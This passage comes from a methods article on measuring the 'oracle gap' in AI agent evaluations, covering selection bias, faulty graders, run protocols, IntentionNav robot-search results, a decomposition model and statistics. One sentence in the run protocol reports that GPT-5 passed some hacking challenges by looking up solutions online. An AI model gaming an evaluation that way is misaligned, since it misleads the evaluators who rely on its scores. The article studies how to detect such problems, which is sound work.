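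On SWE-Bench Pro, the filter models were GPT-5.2, Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and their baselines are 88.0%, 96.0% and 93.3%. The filter runs would all have scored 100%, so these baselines probably come from fresh runs. Selection therefore seems to add around 4 to 12 points, at least on those tasks.

An error of that size would not change LHAW's main finding on MCP-Atlas, since the filter models fell from 100% to between 42% and 47% on the incomplete requests. It matters more for smaller differences. Pu and colleagues note that Opus 4.5 recovered to 78% when it could ask questions, short of its 100% baseline. If a rerun of the full requests gave 90%, almost half of that gap would disappear.

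The remedy is to choose the tasks with one set of runs and measure the oracle-condition score with a fresh set. If the evaluator chose tasks partly because the agent failed them in the inferred-goal condition, as with the outcome-critical variants, that condition needs fresh runs too. Otherwise, bad luck in the selection runs counts as misread intent. Using different models for selection also helps, although tasks that suit one model may be too hard for another.

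Fresh runs remove the inflation but do not make the selected tasks representative. The gap measures misunderstanding on tasks the agent can usually do, and it may be quite different on harder tasks, where requests are often longer and leave more unsaid.

### When the ground truth is wrong

So far, the evaluator's version of the goal has been correct. But sometimes the agent understands a request and fails because the grader checks for something else. In *Boundary-Aware Policy Learning for Agent-Orchestrated Robot Manipulation*, Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026) let Claude Opus 5.5 control a simulated two-armed robot, and it failed 142 of 204 trials. They compared each failure with the final state of the scene and the code of the success check, and attributed only 61 of the failures to the agent.

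The other 81 had several causes. In some trials, the check required a numerical threshold or a target that was not in the instruction. In others, the instruction was ambiguous and the check was based on a different interpretation from the agent's. The rest came from defects in the interface that Fang and colleagues had built, such as a limit on how far the robot could reach.

In another experiment in the same paper, the robot had to put bread in a basket, but the simulator registered success only once the gripper on the idle arm was open, a requirement nobody would infer from the request. Fang and colleagues point out that most robot benchmarks are meant for systems that learn from demonstrations, which can convey such conventions without anyone writing them down.

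The effect on the oracle gap depends on what the oracle goal includes. If it includes the open gripper, the agent can succeed with the oracle goal and will probably fail without it, so a fault in the benchmark looks like misread intent. If the oracle goal is only that the person wants the bread in the basket, the agent may fail in both conditions and appear to have trouble carrying out the task. Interface defects are usually present in both conditions, so they also add to the residual failures.

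In LHAW's "new task" class, the deletion itself creates the same problem. LHAW's judge checks only variants on which every run fails in the same way, so it can miss a variant where the agent correctly does the shortened task in some runs and makes a mistake in others.

To find these errors, people need to check whether the final state satisfies the request, ideally before they see the grader's verdict. They will sometimes disagree. Fang and colleagues did not correct their success rates because, they acknowledge, their own review involved judgments about what an instruction asks for. When reviewers find a faulty task, the evaluator should fix it and rerun both conditions, or drop it from both. Reviewers need to check successes as well as failures, because a grader may accept the wrong book or reject the right one.

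## Running the two conditions

Any difference between the two conditions other than the goal statement can also change the success rate, and its effect is then counted in the oracle gap. For example, if the robot is told which book the woman wants but also starts closer to the sofa, the evaluator can't tell which change helped.

### The protocol

1. Fix the ground-truth goal and the grader before any run. An evaluator who leaves this until later may decide, after seeing what the agent did, that a cushion was an acceptable answer after all. The goal statement and the grader should also use the same record of the truth. In *Decide Before You Move*, a 2026 study of robots that search buildings for named objects, one test replaced the robot's object detector with a set of scene labels. The grader used different labels, and in one building it expected a clock where the first set had none. The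 supposedly perfect detector could therefore never report the target in the 57 clock searches there.

2. Write both prompts before any run, and let them differ only in the goal. If the evaluator keeps revising one prompt until the agent does well, the gap partly measures that effort. Stray facts can matter too. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) compares hundreds of agent configurations and suggests that information about the task may help more than a stronger model or a larger budget.

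3. Keep the model, harness, tools, starting state, step and token budgets, and sampling settings (which control how randomly the model picks its words) the same. Even with the same model, a different harness can change how an agent fails, according to *Terminal Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that work through a command line. Companies can also update a hosted model during an experiment, so the evaluator should alternate between the two conditions instead of finishing one before starting the other. With equal budgets, an agent that spends ten steps on the wrong object has ten fewer left for the right one. That is a real cost of misreading the request and belongs in the gap.

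4. Run every task several times in both conditions. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs of coding agents on 500 software repairs. They evaluated each configuration ten times, and its best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Scores varied even at temperature 0, a setting that should in theory make the model's output repeatable. Single tasks can vary far more. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, the same model scored 0.80 on an expense claim in one run and 0.10 in another. An evaluator with one run per condition could easily mistake such a difference for an effect of stating the goal. Small gaps need many runs: *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites an estimate of about 9 runs per task to detect a 2-point difference and 36 to detect 1 point. Picking the best run afterwards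 makes matters worse, as *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns.

5. Score both conditions with the same grader. If one grader is stricter than another, the gap partly reflects the difference in strictness. A language model that acts as the grader should see the ground-truth goal and the result, but not the agent's prompt. Otherwise, it may be more lenient when the request was vague.

6. Keep the traces, meaning the full record of what the agent read, wrote and did. Without them, the evaluator can't check whether the agent used the stated goal or how it passed. Staff at NIST, the US standards institute, read transcripts of hacking challenges and found that GPT-5 had passed some of them by looking up solutions online. A success rate alone would have hidden this. *AI Agent Systems* (2026) recommends that evaluators also log tool inputs and outputs and report the version of the environment.

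### Finding an object from an indirect request

*IntentionNav* (Qian, Li and colleagues, 2026) followed much of this protocol with a simulated robot. A person might say "I need something to warm this food", and the robot has to find the right object, perhaps a microwave, and stop near it. The robot receives colour and depth images and its own position, but never the name of the object.

The benchmark has 500 requests, set in 176 simulated apartments, with targets from 64 categories. Each request is worded four ways (formal, natural, casual and emotional), with the same target and starting position. The robot has 30 steps, about twice the number of decisions people needed on the same kind of route. In pilot runs, a limit of 40 steps mostly added aimless wandering, so the 30-step limit probably causes few of the failures.

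Qian and colleagues selected the requests from 17,624 automatically generated sets. They checked that no wording named the target or used a close synonym, since a robot that reads "microwave" in the request is already in the oracle condition. They also checked that each target was physically unique. If an apartment had two chairs, a robot told to find a "chair" could go to the wrong one and fail even in the oracle condition. They audited 250 of the 500 items by hand, and all 250 passed after corrections. After a final check, they replaced 17 items whose targets were not unique and 10 with visual problems.

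These checks are weaker evidence that the robot could have inferred the goal. The rules require that only one object satisfy the request, but the dataset's Hugging Face page requires only that the scene contain one object of the target's category. A kitchen with one microwave and one oven meets this weaker condition, although either could warm the food. The grader therefore marks a robot wrong for stopping at the oven, even though that is a sensible choice.

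A language model also rated how clearly each request pointed to its target, but it saw the target's name, a photo of the room and all four wordings together, while the robot gets one wording and no name. Clues look more convincing to a reader who already knows the answer, so some goals may not be recoverable from what the robot gets, which would enlarge the oracle gap.

### Measuring each stage of the search

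Three models each ran all 2,000 instructions in the same harness. Qian and colleagues recorded whether the robot named the right category, whether it ever came within 2 metres of the target, and whether it ended within 2 metres, their main measure of success. The strictest measure requires it to end within 1 metre with the target in view. These are the results, in per cent of runs.

| Model | Named the right category | Came within 2 m | Ended within 2 m | Ended within 1 m, target in view |
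|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.4 | 69.1 | 24.9 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 44.1 | 68.1 | 24.1 | 4.8 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 50.4 | 69.0 | 25.7 | 6.6 |
| Average | 48.3 | 68.7 | 24.9 | 5.5 |

The largest drop is between runs that reach the target's neighbourhood and runs that end there. Qian and colleagues conclude that failures are concentrated after the robot arrives, when it has to confirm what it sees and stop. That is probably too strong, because the robot came near the target in 68.7% of runs but named the right category in only 48.3%. In at least 20% of runs, then, it came near the target without correctly identifying what it was looking for. If the target is a microwave, a robot that passes it on the way to the stove counts as having reached the neighbourhood, but it may have misread what the person wanted.

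The strictest measure is also hard to interpret. Only 12.0% of runs ended within 1 metre at all, so the shorter distance requirement accounts for most of the drop from 24.9% to 5.5%. Qian and colleagues measure distance to the target's position. If that means the centre of the object, a robot right beside a wide bed might still be more than 1 metre away.

Average success varied little with wording, from 23.9% for casual requests to 26.7% for formal ones. But depending on the model, only 5.6% to 9.6% of requests succeeded in all four wordings. Each request was run only once per wording, so these low rates don't establish that the robot is very sensitive to phrasing. It might have succeeded four times out of four just as rarely if the wording had been identical each time.

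The type of clue made a larger difference. Success averaged 28.7% when the request mentioned an activity and 25.1% when it expressed the speaker's feelings or needs. It was 19.2% when the request described a condition of the surroundings and 18.5% when it described only what the object does or looks like. Qian and colleagues attribute the differences to the kind of inference each clue requires. However, as with HandMeThat's levels of ambiguity, the groups contain different tasks, and objects described by their function may be harder to find. Oracle runs broken down by type of clue would show whether the differences persist when the robot knows the object's name.

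### The oracle test

Qian and colleagues ran the oracle condition with Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite and compared it with the same model's runs on the formal wording. They replaced the request with the name of the target category and kept the same scenes, starting positions, perception system, mapping and stopping rule.

| Measure | Formal request (%) | Category named (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
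| Came within 2 m | 70.6 | 77.6 | 7.0 |
| Ended within 2 m | 28.0 | 44.8 | 16.8 |
| Ended within 1 m, target in view | 6.6 | 12.4 | 5.8 |

The oracle gap on the main measure is 16.8 points. The paper's 95% confidence interval of 40.8% to 49.4% is for the success rate with the category named, not for the gap.

Over 500 episodes, the robot came near the target 353 times when given the request and 388 times when given the name, while its successes rose from 140 to 224. With the request, about 40% of the runs that came near the target ended there. At that rate, the 35 extra visits would account for only about 14 of the 84 extra successes. Most of the gain therefore came from the robot ending at the target more often once it had come near it, as one would expect if it had not known what it was looking for when given the request.

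The gap is smaller for formal requests than it would be for the other three wordings, because Gemini did best on formal requests. In the oracle runs, the category name replaces the request entirely, so the same runs can serve as the comparison for all four wordings. The gap would be 20.2 points for natural requests, 19.8 for casual ones and 19.6 for emotional ones.

A more serious limit is that only Gemini, of the three models, had oracle runs. Qwen3.6-Plus identified fewer targets than Gemini, so it might gain more from being given the target's name, unless it is also worse at finding objects. Qian and colleagues also report no repeated runs, so we can't tell from the test which requests the robot reliably misreads.

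Even when given the target object's category, the robot failed in 276 of the 500 runs, so identifying the needed object correctly every time would still have left it with more failures than successes. In 112 of the failed runs it never came within 2 metres of the target, and in the other 164 it came within that distance but ended somewhere else.

### What the name does for the object detector

Qian and colleagues used the same perception system in both conditions, but the oracle may have changed the system's input. The robot uses Grounding DINO (Liu et al., 2023), a detector that looks for objects matching a piece of text. The language model infers a category from the request, and the harness runs the detector, but Qian and colleagues do not specify what text the detector receives.

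If the detector receives the original request, the oracle changes its query from a sentence about warming food to the word "microwave", which would make detection much easier. *Visual Intention Grounding for Egocentric Assistants* (Sun, Xiao et al., 2025) found that models which locate objects from text often select objects that the sentence mentions. When a person wants to "gather my phone and belongings", such a model may select the phone when the person needs a handbag. A robot that had correctly worked out "microwave" would therefore still do better with the oracle, because its detector would get a usable query. The gap between the two conditions would then overstate how often the robot misread the request.

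More likely, the detector receives the category that the language model inferred. If that category is wrong, the detector searches for the wrong object, and the failure belongs in the gap because it comes from misreading the request. The exact word may also matter. The benchmark accepts synonyms when it checks the inferred category, so "toilet" is correct where the official label is "closestool". If the oracle gives the detector the rarer "closestool", the target could be harder to find, which would make the gap too small.

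Detection can matter a lot even when the robot is given the object's name. In *Decide Before You Move*, success on six categories of named objects was 59.5% with one detector, 63.3% with another and 81.7% when scene labels replaced the detector. The wording given to the detector also matters. In *DRIVE-Nav* (2026), when the robot's language model spots the target but the detector does not, the model generates other phrases for the object until the detector finds it, for up to five rounds.

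An evaluator can fix this by giving the detector the same list of all 64 categories in both conditions and letting the language model choose among the detected objects. The detector's query would then no longer depend on whether the robot is given the goal, though the longer list may produce more false detections. The code and run records on Hugging Face may show what the detector received for the existing results.

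### The "intent gap" measures something else

*IntentionNav* also reports an "intent gap" of 23.4 points, which is easy to confuse with the oracle gap. It is the share of runs in which the robot named the right category, 48.3%, minus the share in which it succeeded, 24.9%. Despite its name, it reflects execution failures, which happen after the robot has identified the target.

A robot that identifies every target but reaches only a quarter of them would have an intent gap of 75 points, even though naming the target would not help it. If another robot identifies only a quarter of the targets but reaches all of those, its intent gap is zero, yet naming the target could raise its success rate by up to 75 points.

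The three real models show the same problem on a smaller scale. Qwen3.6-Plus was the worst at identifying targets, yet it had the smallest intent gap, at 19.9 points, compared with 24.7 for Gemini and 25.5 for GPT-5.4. Anyone using this gap to measure misread intent would wrongly conclude that Qwen misread intent the least.

The figure may also undercount execution failures. A robot can succeed by accident if it goes to the wrong object and the right one is within 2 metres. Each accidental success cancels out a run in which the robot had the right target and failed to reach it, so the true share of such failures is at least 23.4%.

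## Computing the gap and what it can support

Calculating the oracle gap takes a single subtraction, but agents with very different problems can have the same gap. A simple model of the two conditions shows what contributes to the gap and when it equals the performance lost to misread intent.

### What the gap contains

The model has five quantities:

- S_o is the agent's success rate when the evaluator states the goal.
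- S_i is its success rate when it has to infer the goal.
- p is its chance of inferring the goal correctly.
- a is its success rate after a correct inference.
- b is its success rate after a wrong inference.

b can be above zero because agents sometimes succeed by accident. A robot that thinks the woman wants whatever is nearest may still hand her the book.

When the agent has to infer the goal, it gets it either right or wrong, so

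S_i = pa + (1 − p)b

Subtracting this from S_o, then adding and subtracting a, gives

S_o − S_i = (S_o − a) + (1 − p)(a − b)

The product (1 − p)(a − b) is the success lost to misreading, which is how often the agent gets the goal wrong times how much its success rate drops when it does. The remainder, S_o − a, is zero if the agent does as well with a stated goal as it does after inferring the goal correctly.

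The hypothetical agent that succeeded on 59 of 100 tasks without the goal and 80 with it fits this model if p = 0.7, a = 0.8 and b = 0.1. Its success rate without the goal is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.59. Since S_o is also 0.8, the remainder is zero, and misreading accounts for the whole gap of 0.21.

The agent understands 70 of the 100 requests and completes 56 of them. It misreads the other 30 and passes 3 of those by luck. If the evaluator states the goal, the agent completes 24 of those 30, 21 more than before. The 20 remaining failures are 14 tasks it had understood without being told the goal and 6 it had misread and still fails with the right goal.

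If the goal statement also reveals part of the method and S_o rises to 0.9, the gap becomes 0.31, of which 0.10 has nothing to do with misreading. An evaluator who sees only the two success rates would overestimate the effect of misreading by almost half.

### When the remainder is not an error

Subtracting the remainder is not always right, even if evaluators can estimate it, because it also reflects differences between tasks. Requests that are hard to understand may also be hard to carry out. Suppose that with the goal stated, the agent completes 80% of the tasks it would have understood anyway, but only 50% of those it would have misread. Then S_o is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.71, and the gap is 0.12. The formula splits this gap into 0.21 for misreading and a remainder of −0.09.

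In this case the gap itself is the better estimate. Stating the goal raises the agent's successes on the 30 misread tasks from 3 to 15, so misreading accounts for 12 of its failures. The 0.21 figure is too high because it is calculated as if the agent would have done as well on the misread tasks as on the others.

A different split keeps the two kinds of task apart. Let a′ be the agent's success rate with the goal stated on tasks it would have understood anyway, and m its success rate with the goal stated on tasks it would have misread. Then

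S_o − S_i = p(a′ − a) + (1 − p)(m − b)

On tasks the agent would have understood, stating the goal adds no information, so a′ − a comes from something else in the oracle condition, such as a leaked method or a longer prompt. Evaluators can estimate this difference from unambiguous requests, such as those at Level 1 in HandMeThat. The term (1 − p)(m − b) is the gain on misread tasks. If the oracle adds only the goal, this gain equals the loss from misreading. Otherwise, it also includes some of the effects of the other additions.

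The model also treats every reading as either right or wrong. An agent may look for a cushion, realise after ten steps that the woman meant the book, and then run out of time. If the evaluator counts this as a correct inference, the lost time lowers a, and the loss is counted in the p(a′ − a) term even though a misreading caused it. Tests with unambiguous requests would not reveal this error, since the agent would have no misreading to correct.

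Even if the oracle has no side effects, the two success rates do not determine how often the agent misreads requests. An agent with p = 0.475, a = 0.8 and b = 0.4 also succeeds 59% of the time without the goal and, if its tasks are equally difficult, 80% of the time with it. It misreads more than half of its requests but often succeeds anyway, perhaps because there are only a few objects to choose from. The gap does give a minimum misreading rate. Since each misread request can add at most one success, an agent with a gap of 21 points must have misread at least 21% of its requests, provided the oracle did not help in other ways.

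### Three ways to report one result

In the object-search test by Qian and colleagues, the robot succeeded in 44.8% of runs when it was told the target category and in 28.0% when it had to infer the target. This result has at least three accurate summaries.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Difference (the oracle gap) | 0.448 − 0.280 | 16.8 points |
| Share of oracle success lost | 0.168 / 0.448 | 37.5% |
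| Share of failures removed | 0.168 / 0.720 | 23.3% |

A report should always include the success rates with and without the target named, so that readers can calculate whichever measure they need. The same runs can be summarized as "the robot loses over a third of its successes when it has to infer the target," which sounds like a serious problem with understanding, or as "naming the target prevents less than a quarter of failures," which sounds like a minor one.

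The difference is the most useful measure for deciding whether to fix the problem. If the robot always knew the target, about 17 more of every 100 requests would succeed.

The share of oracle success lost is closer to a measure of understanding. When the remainder is zero, it equals

(1 − p)(1 − b/a)

If a wrong guess never leads to success, b is zero and this share is the rate at which the agent misreads requests. The robot would then have misread 37.5% of them, or more if some wrong guesses succeeded by accident. Impossible tasks also cancel out of the share. If a tenth of the tasks have a broken grader that rejects everything, both success rates fall by a tenth, which shrinks the difference but leaves the share unchanged.

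The share of failures removed by stating the goal depends heavily on how well the agent carries out tasks. If two agents understand goals equally well but one makes more execution mistakes, stating the goal removes a much smaller share of that agent's failures, while it removes most of the failures of an agent that rarely makes other mistakes. A developer can use this share to see which problem accounts for more of an agent's current failures, but it is a poor way to compare how well two agents understand people.

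### Comparing two agents

The choice of measure can change which of two agents appears to understand users better. Here are three hypothetical agents, with success rates in per cent.

| Agent | Goal stated | Goal inferred | Difference | Oracle success lost | Failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 60 | 30 points | 33% | 75% |
| B | 45 | 30 | 15 points | 33% | 21% |
| C | 45 | 25 | 20 points | 44% | 27% |

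Agent A's gap is twice as large as agent B's, but both lose a third of their successes. If wrong guesses never succeed and the remainder is zero, both agents understand two-thirds of the requests. A loses more points because it is better at the tasks, so it would probably have completed each request it misreads. A's gap is also larger than agent C's, but C loses a larger share of its successes and, under the same assumptions, misreads more requests.

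Epidemiologists have the same problem when they ask whether a treatment works better in one group than in another. According to *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data*, if the treatment and the group both affect the outcome, the treatment's effect will always differ between groups on the difference scale, the ratio scale or both. Likewise, if stating the goal helps and one agent is more capable than the other, the benefit of stating the goal will differ between the agents on at least one scale. That difference is therefore informative only if the evaluator has a reason to prefer the scale on which it appears.

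*Annual Research Review*, an article on developmental disorders, uses differences for questions of public health, where the number of people affected matters, and ratios for questions about mechanism when causes act in sequence. The same reasoning applies to an agent that first infers a goal and then pursues it, because its chances of success at the two stages multiply. The ratio is therefore the natural measure of how well the agent understands the goal, as long as accidental successes are rare.

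The gap is also limited when success rates are very low or very high. An agent that succeeds on 5% of tasks with the goal stated cannot have a gap above 5 points, even if it misreads every request. This is a floor effect, as with the weak network in HandMeThat. An agent that succeeds on 95% of tasks without the goal stated can gain at most 5 points when it is stated.

Because of the floor, an agent's gap can grow as it improves. If a new version of agent B carried out tasks twice as well but understood requests no better, it would have agent A's success rates, and its gap would rise from 15 points to 30. A developer who tracked only the difference might think the update had damaged its understanding of users. The ratio avoids that mistake but becomes unreliable when success is rare. An agent that passes 4 of 100 tasks with the goal and 2 without it loses half its successes, but a couple of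 lucky runs could easily account for that.

Scoring each task by the best of several attempts can create a ceiling effect that single runs don't have. Suppose an agent has an 80% chance of success on each task with the goal stated and a 59% chance without it. If one success in three attempts is enough, the rates become 99.2% and 93.1%, and the gap shrinks from 21 points to 6. If all three attempts must succeed, the rates are 51.2% and 20.5%, and the gap grows to 31 points. The average success rate of single runs is the safest basis for the gap because the model applies to it directly.

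### What a pair of runs shows about one task

If an evaluator runs each task once per condition, each task has four possible outcomes. The hypothetical agent with p = 0.7, a = 0.8 and b = 0.1 would on average produce these results on 100 tasks, assuming they are all equally difficult once it knows the goal.

| | Passes without the goal | Fails without the goal |
|---|---|---|
| **Passes with the goal** | 47 | 33 |
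| **Fails with the goal** | 12 | 8 |

The gap is (33 − 12) / 100, or 21 points, as before. It also seems natural to classify the individual failures. The 33 tasks that the agent failed without the goal but passed with it would be misread requests, and the 8 it failed both times would be execution failures.

Both conclusions are often wrong. Of the 33 tasks, the agent misread only about 22. It understood the other 11 but failed them by chance in one run and passed them in the next. Of the 8 tasks that it failed in both runs, it misread about 5 and then failed for another reason when the evaluator stated the goal. The 12 tasks that it passed only without the stated goal are a warning sign, because stating the goal did no harm in this example and all 12 are therefore due to chance.

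An agent that understands every request may still pass each task only half the time. If it attempts 100 tasks once without the stated goal and once with it, on average 25 will fail without the goal and pass with it. Another 25 will do the opposite, so the gap will correctly be close to zero. But an evaluator who looks at a single task that failed without the goal and passed with it can't conclude that the agent misread the request.

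Real agents are random enough for this to matter. Bjarnason and colleagues describe two runs of a coding agent on the same repair to the web framework Django at temperature 0. The model's output was identical for the first 93 tokens (word fragments), but then one run searched a single file while the other searched the whole directory. The run that searched a single file put the new code in the wrong place and failed, and the other succeeded. If the successful run had been an oracle run, stating the goal would have appeared to fix a misunderstanding.

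Their results also show how common such tasks are. One of their agents, DeepSWE-preview, solved 52.9% of tasks at least once in five attempts but only 15.5% in all five. It therefore both succeeded and failed on 37% of tasks under identical conditions. A stronger agent, Devstral-2, still had mixed results on 27%.

### Repeating the runs on each task

Medical researchers face the same kind of randomness when they test whether a drug works for a particular patient. A patient who improves on the drug might have improved without it. *Response heterogeneity*, an article on psychiatry and chronic pain, explains that identifying an individual response requires giving the same patient both the drug and the placebo more than once. Such trials are rare because they are slow and expensive, and because the first treatment has to wear off completely before the next begins. Repeated runs are easier for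 agent evaluators, who can reset the environment and start each run without any memory of the last.

A few runs per task are enough to find the clearest cases. Suppose again that stating the goal has no effect and the agent passes every task half the time. The chance that it passes all three runs with the goal and fails all three without it is 1 in 64, so about 8 of 500 tasks would show this pattern by luck. With five runs per condition, the chance falls to 1 in 1,024, so probably at most one task in 500 would show it.

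Measuring the size of the effect on one task takes many more runs. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) reports success rates for individual questions over 64 trials each, and the confidence intervals are still wide. If an agent answers a question correctly about half the time, the uncertainty after 64 trials is roughly 12 percentage points in either direction.

Repeated runs can show that stating the goal helps on a task, but not why a particular run failed. Suppose an agent passes a task in 90% of runs with the goal and 30% without it. Of every 100 runs without the goal, 70 fail. Stating the goal would have prevented at least 60 of those failures, because the success rate rises by 60 points. It may have prevented all 70, if the 10 runs that fail with the goal would have succeeded without it. Misreading is therefore a very likely cause of any one of these failures, but the evaluator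 cannot tell which of them would have happened anyway.

When only the overall success rates are available, the range is much wider. In the test by Qian and colleagues, 360 of the 500 runs failed without the target's name. The two success rates imply that naming the target would have rescued at least 84 and at most 224 of these runs. *Quantifying Individual Risk for Binary Outcomes* (2024) deals with the medical version of this problem, which is to estimate the share of patients who do worse with a treatment than they would have without it. Standard assumptions about how patients came to be treated are not enough to determine that share, and the range calculated from success rates alone is often too wide to be useful. The paper narrows the range by making assumptions about how strongly a patient's outcomes with and without treatment are related.

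### The uncertainty in the gap

This randomness doesn't bias the average gap, but it makes the gap less precise. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats an evaluation's questions as a random sample from a much larger set of possible questions. The standard error then estimates how much the result would typically vary if the evaluator drew a different sample and ran the agent again. When two conditions use the same tasks, Miller recommends calculating the standard error from the difference on each task.

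Let D be the result with the goal minus the result without it on one task. With a single run per condition, D is 1, 0 or −1. With several runs, it is the difference between the two average success rates on that task. For n tasks, the standard error of the gap is

SE = √[ Σ(D − gap)² / (n(n − 1)) ]

In the example with 100 tasks, D is 1 for 33 tasks, −1 for 12 and 0 for 55, so the gap is 21 points. The standard error is 6.4 points, and the 95% confidence interval (the gap plus or minus 1.96 standard errors) runs from roughly 8 to 34 points. That range is wide enough that misread intent could be a minor problem for this agent or its main one.

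Comparing results task by task usually narrows the interval, because tasks that are hard for an agent in one condition tend to be hard in the other. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) found that, across 40 comparisons of language models on a public leaderboard, a formula that ignored the pairing typically required about twice as many questions as one that accounted for it. The 100-task example gains nothing from pairing because it assumes that all tasks are equally difficult once the agent knows the goal, which is rarely true of real tasks.

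The standard error of the robot's 16.8-point gap depends on how many tasks had different outcomes in the two conditions. The success rates alone limit it to between 1.7 and 3.7 points. Even a standard error of 3.7 points gives an interval of about 9 to 24 points, clearly above zero.

That calculation treats the 500 requests as independent, although they share 176 apartments. If the robot gains a lot from the target's name in one cluttered kitchen, it may gain a lot on every request set there, and those requests then provide less information than the same number in separate apartments. Miller's remedy is a clustered standard error, which adds up the deviations within each group before squaring them:

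SE = (1/n) √[ Σ over groups of (Σ(D − gap) within the group)² ]

On one reading test with many questions about each passage, this tripled the standard error of a model's score. The interval would include zero only if the robot's standard error were more than twice its largest possible value, so the gap is probably real.

### Testing whether there is a gap at all

McNemar's test is the usual test for pairs of pass-or-fail results. It uses only the tasks with different outcomes in the two conditions because, as *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) explains in its account of the method, pairs with the same outcome carry no information about a difference. If u is the number of tasks passed only with the goal and v the number passed only without it, the test statistic is

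χ² = (|u − v| − 1)² / (u + v)

For the 100-task example, the test statistic is (21 − 1)² / 45 = 8.9. Values above 3.84 are significant at the 5% level. If stating the goal made no difference, a value this large would occur by chance about 3 times in 1,000.

The formula is an approximation that works poorly when few tasks have different outcomes. An exact version treats each of those tasks as a coin toss and calculates how often a fair coin would give a result at least as uneven. The two versions can disagree in borderline cases even with plenty of data. Kotawala compares two models whose scores differed by 0.46 points on 10,042 questions. The approximate test gave a p-value of 0.049 and the exact one 0.054, so the difference was significant at the 0.05 level only under the approximate test. A result that depends on the choice of test is too weak to rely on either way.

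McNemar's test needs a single pass or fail for each task in each condition. An evaluator with several runs per task can instead use the standard error or a bootstrap. For the bootstrap, the evaluator randomly draws tasks from the original set, allowing repeats, until the sample is the same size as the set. The evaluator keeps each task's results from both conditions together and recalculates the gap. After several thousand repetitions, the range of the middle 95% of the gaps is the 95% confidence interval.

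Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for simple averages, and Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that it agrees with the direct calculation. The bootstrap is more useful for the share of oracle success lost, which is a ratio of two uncertain numbers. In the 100-task example, that share is 26%, with an interval of roughly 11% to 39%.

When tasks are related, the bootstrap has to resample them as whole groups. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), for instance, resamples questions together with all their paraphrases. An evaluator who words each request in four ways should likewise resample the request with all four wordings, or the interval will be too narrow.

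### How many tasks and how many runs

It is better to work out the required number of tasks before running anything. With one run per condition, the number needed to detect a gap of size δ is

n = 7.85 × (d − δ²) / δ²

where d is the share of tasks with different outcomes in the two conditions. The factor 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting the gap with a 5% risk of a false alarm. If 45% of tasks have different outcomes, as in the example, an evaluator needs about 73 tasks to detect a gap of 21 points, 346 for 10 points and 1,405 for 5 points. Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of tasks.

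Running each task several times is an alternative to writing more tasks, but it helps only up to a point. Miller's version of the formula separates the two sources of noise:

n = 7.85 × (ω² + σ_o²/K + σ_i²/K) / δ²

K is the number of runs per task in each condition, and σ_o² and σ_i² measure how much results vary between runs of the same task with and without the goal, respectively. ω² measures how much the true benefit of stating the goal varies between tasks, and extra runs don't reduce it. In one of Miller's examples, which has 198 questions, increasing the runs per question from one to ten lowers the smallest detectable difference from about 13 points to under 8.

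Wang compared many pairs of language models and found that run-to-run noise is usually larger than the noise from the choice of questions, so averaging over runs can make a comparison much more sensitive. This may be less true for oracle ablations. If only some requests are ambiguous, stating the goal helps a lot on those tasks and not at all on the rest, which makes ω² large. Suppose the agent in the example always misreads the same 30 of its 100 tasks. Ten runs per condition would reduce the standard error from over 6 points to 3.6, but getting it below 3.2 would require more tasks, regardless of the number of runs.

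Miller advises against setting the temperature to 0 to remove the noise, because this changes the model's behaviour and can increase the variation between questions. In experiments by Bjarnason and colleagues, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of tasks at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at 0. Measuring the oracle gap at temperature 0 would therefore mean testing a weaker agent than the one people use.

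Comparing the gaps of two agents takes more data than measuring either one, because the comparison combines the uncertainty of four success rates. If the two gaps vary independently and each agent's outcome differs between the two conditions on 45% of tasks, an evaluator needs about 700 tasks to detect a 10-point difference between the gaps, twice as many as for a 10-point gap in one agent. Comparing more agents makes it more likely that some pair will appear to differ by chance. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) extends Miller's approach to any number of models and recommends correcting for the number of comparisons. The same correction applies when an evaluator calculates gaps for many types of request and reports only the largest.

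## Wording, length and format as rival explanations

A gap in success rate can be too large to be chance and still have little to do with misread intent. In the object-search test by Qian and colleagues, the robot read either a request like "I need something to warm this food" or a name like "microwave". The name identifies the object, but it is also shorter, more explicit and in a different format. In other tests, the stated goal makes the prompt longer, repeats part of the request or moves the key fact to the end. Any of these differences could change the success rate of an agent that already understood the request. This is prompt sensitivity, a change in success caused by wording, length or format when the meaning stays the same.

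### How much wording matters

In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) measured prompt sensitivity in Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, two leading models of late 2025, and in six open models. They altered the questions in six multiple-choice benchmarks without changing the right answers. The alterations were typos or spacing errors, stray quotation marks or line breaks around the prompt, added text such as a persona or an emotional phrase, and paraphrases by GPT-4o. For each type of change, the table shows how many percentage points of accuracy were lost to the most harmful version, averaged over the benchmarks.

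| Model | Typos and spacing | Stray characters | Added text | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Paraphrasing hardly affected Claude, but it lowered GPT-5's score by 5.7 points, enough to be mistaken for a small oracle gap. GPT-5 used minimal reasoning in this test and might do better with more reasoning. The figures come from single runs, so they include run-to-run noise. Picking the most harmful version of each change also makes the losses look larger.

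Romanou and colleagues suggest that paraphrases by a language model may be easier to answer because they standardise the language. The same could happen in an oracle ablation if people write the requests and a language model writes the goal statements. The oracle prompts would then be easier to read as well as more informative.

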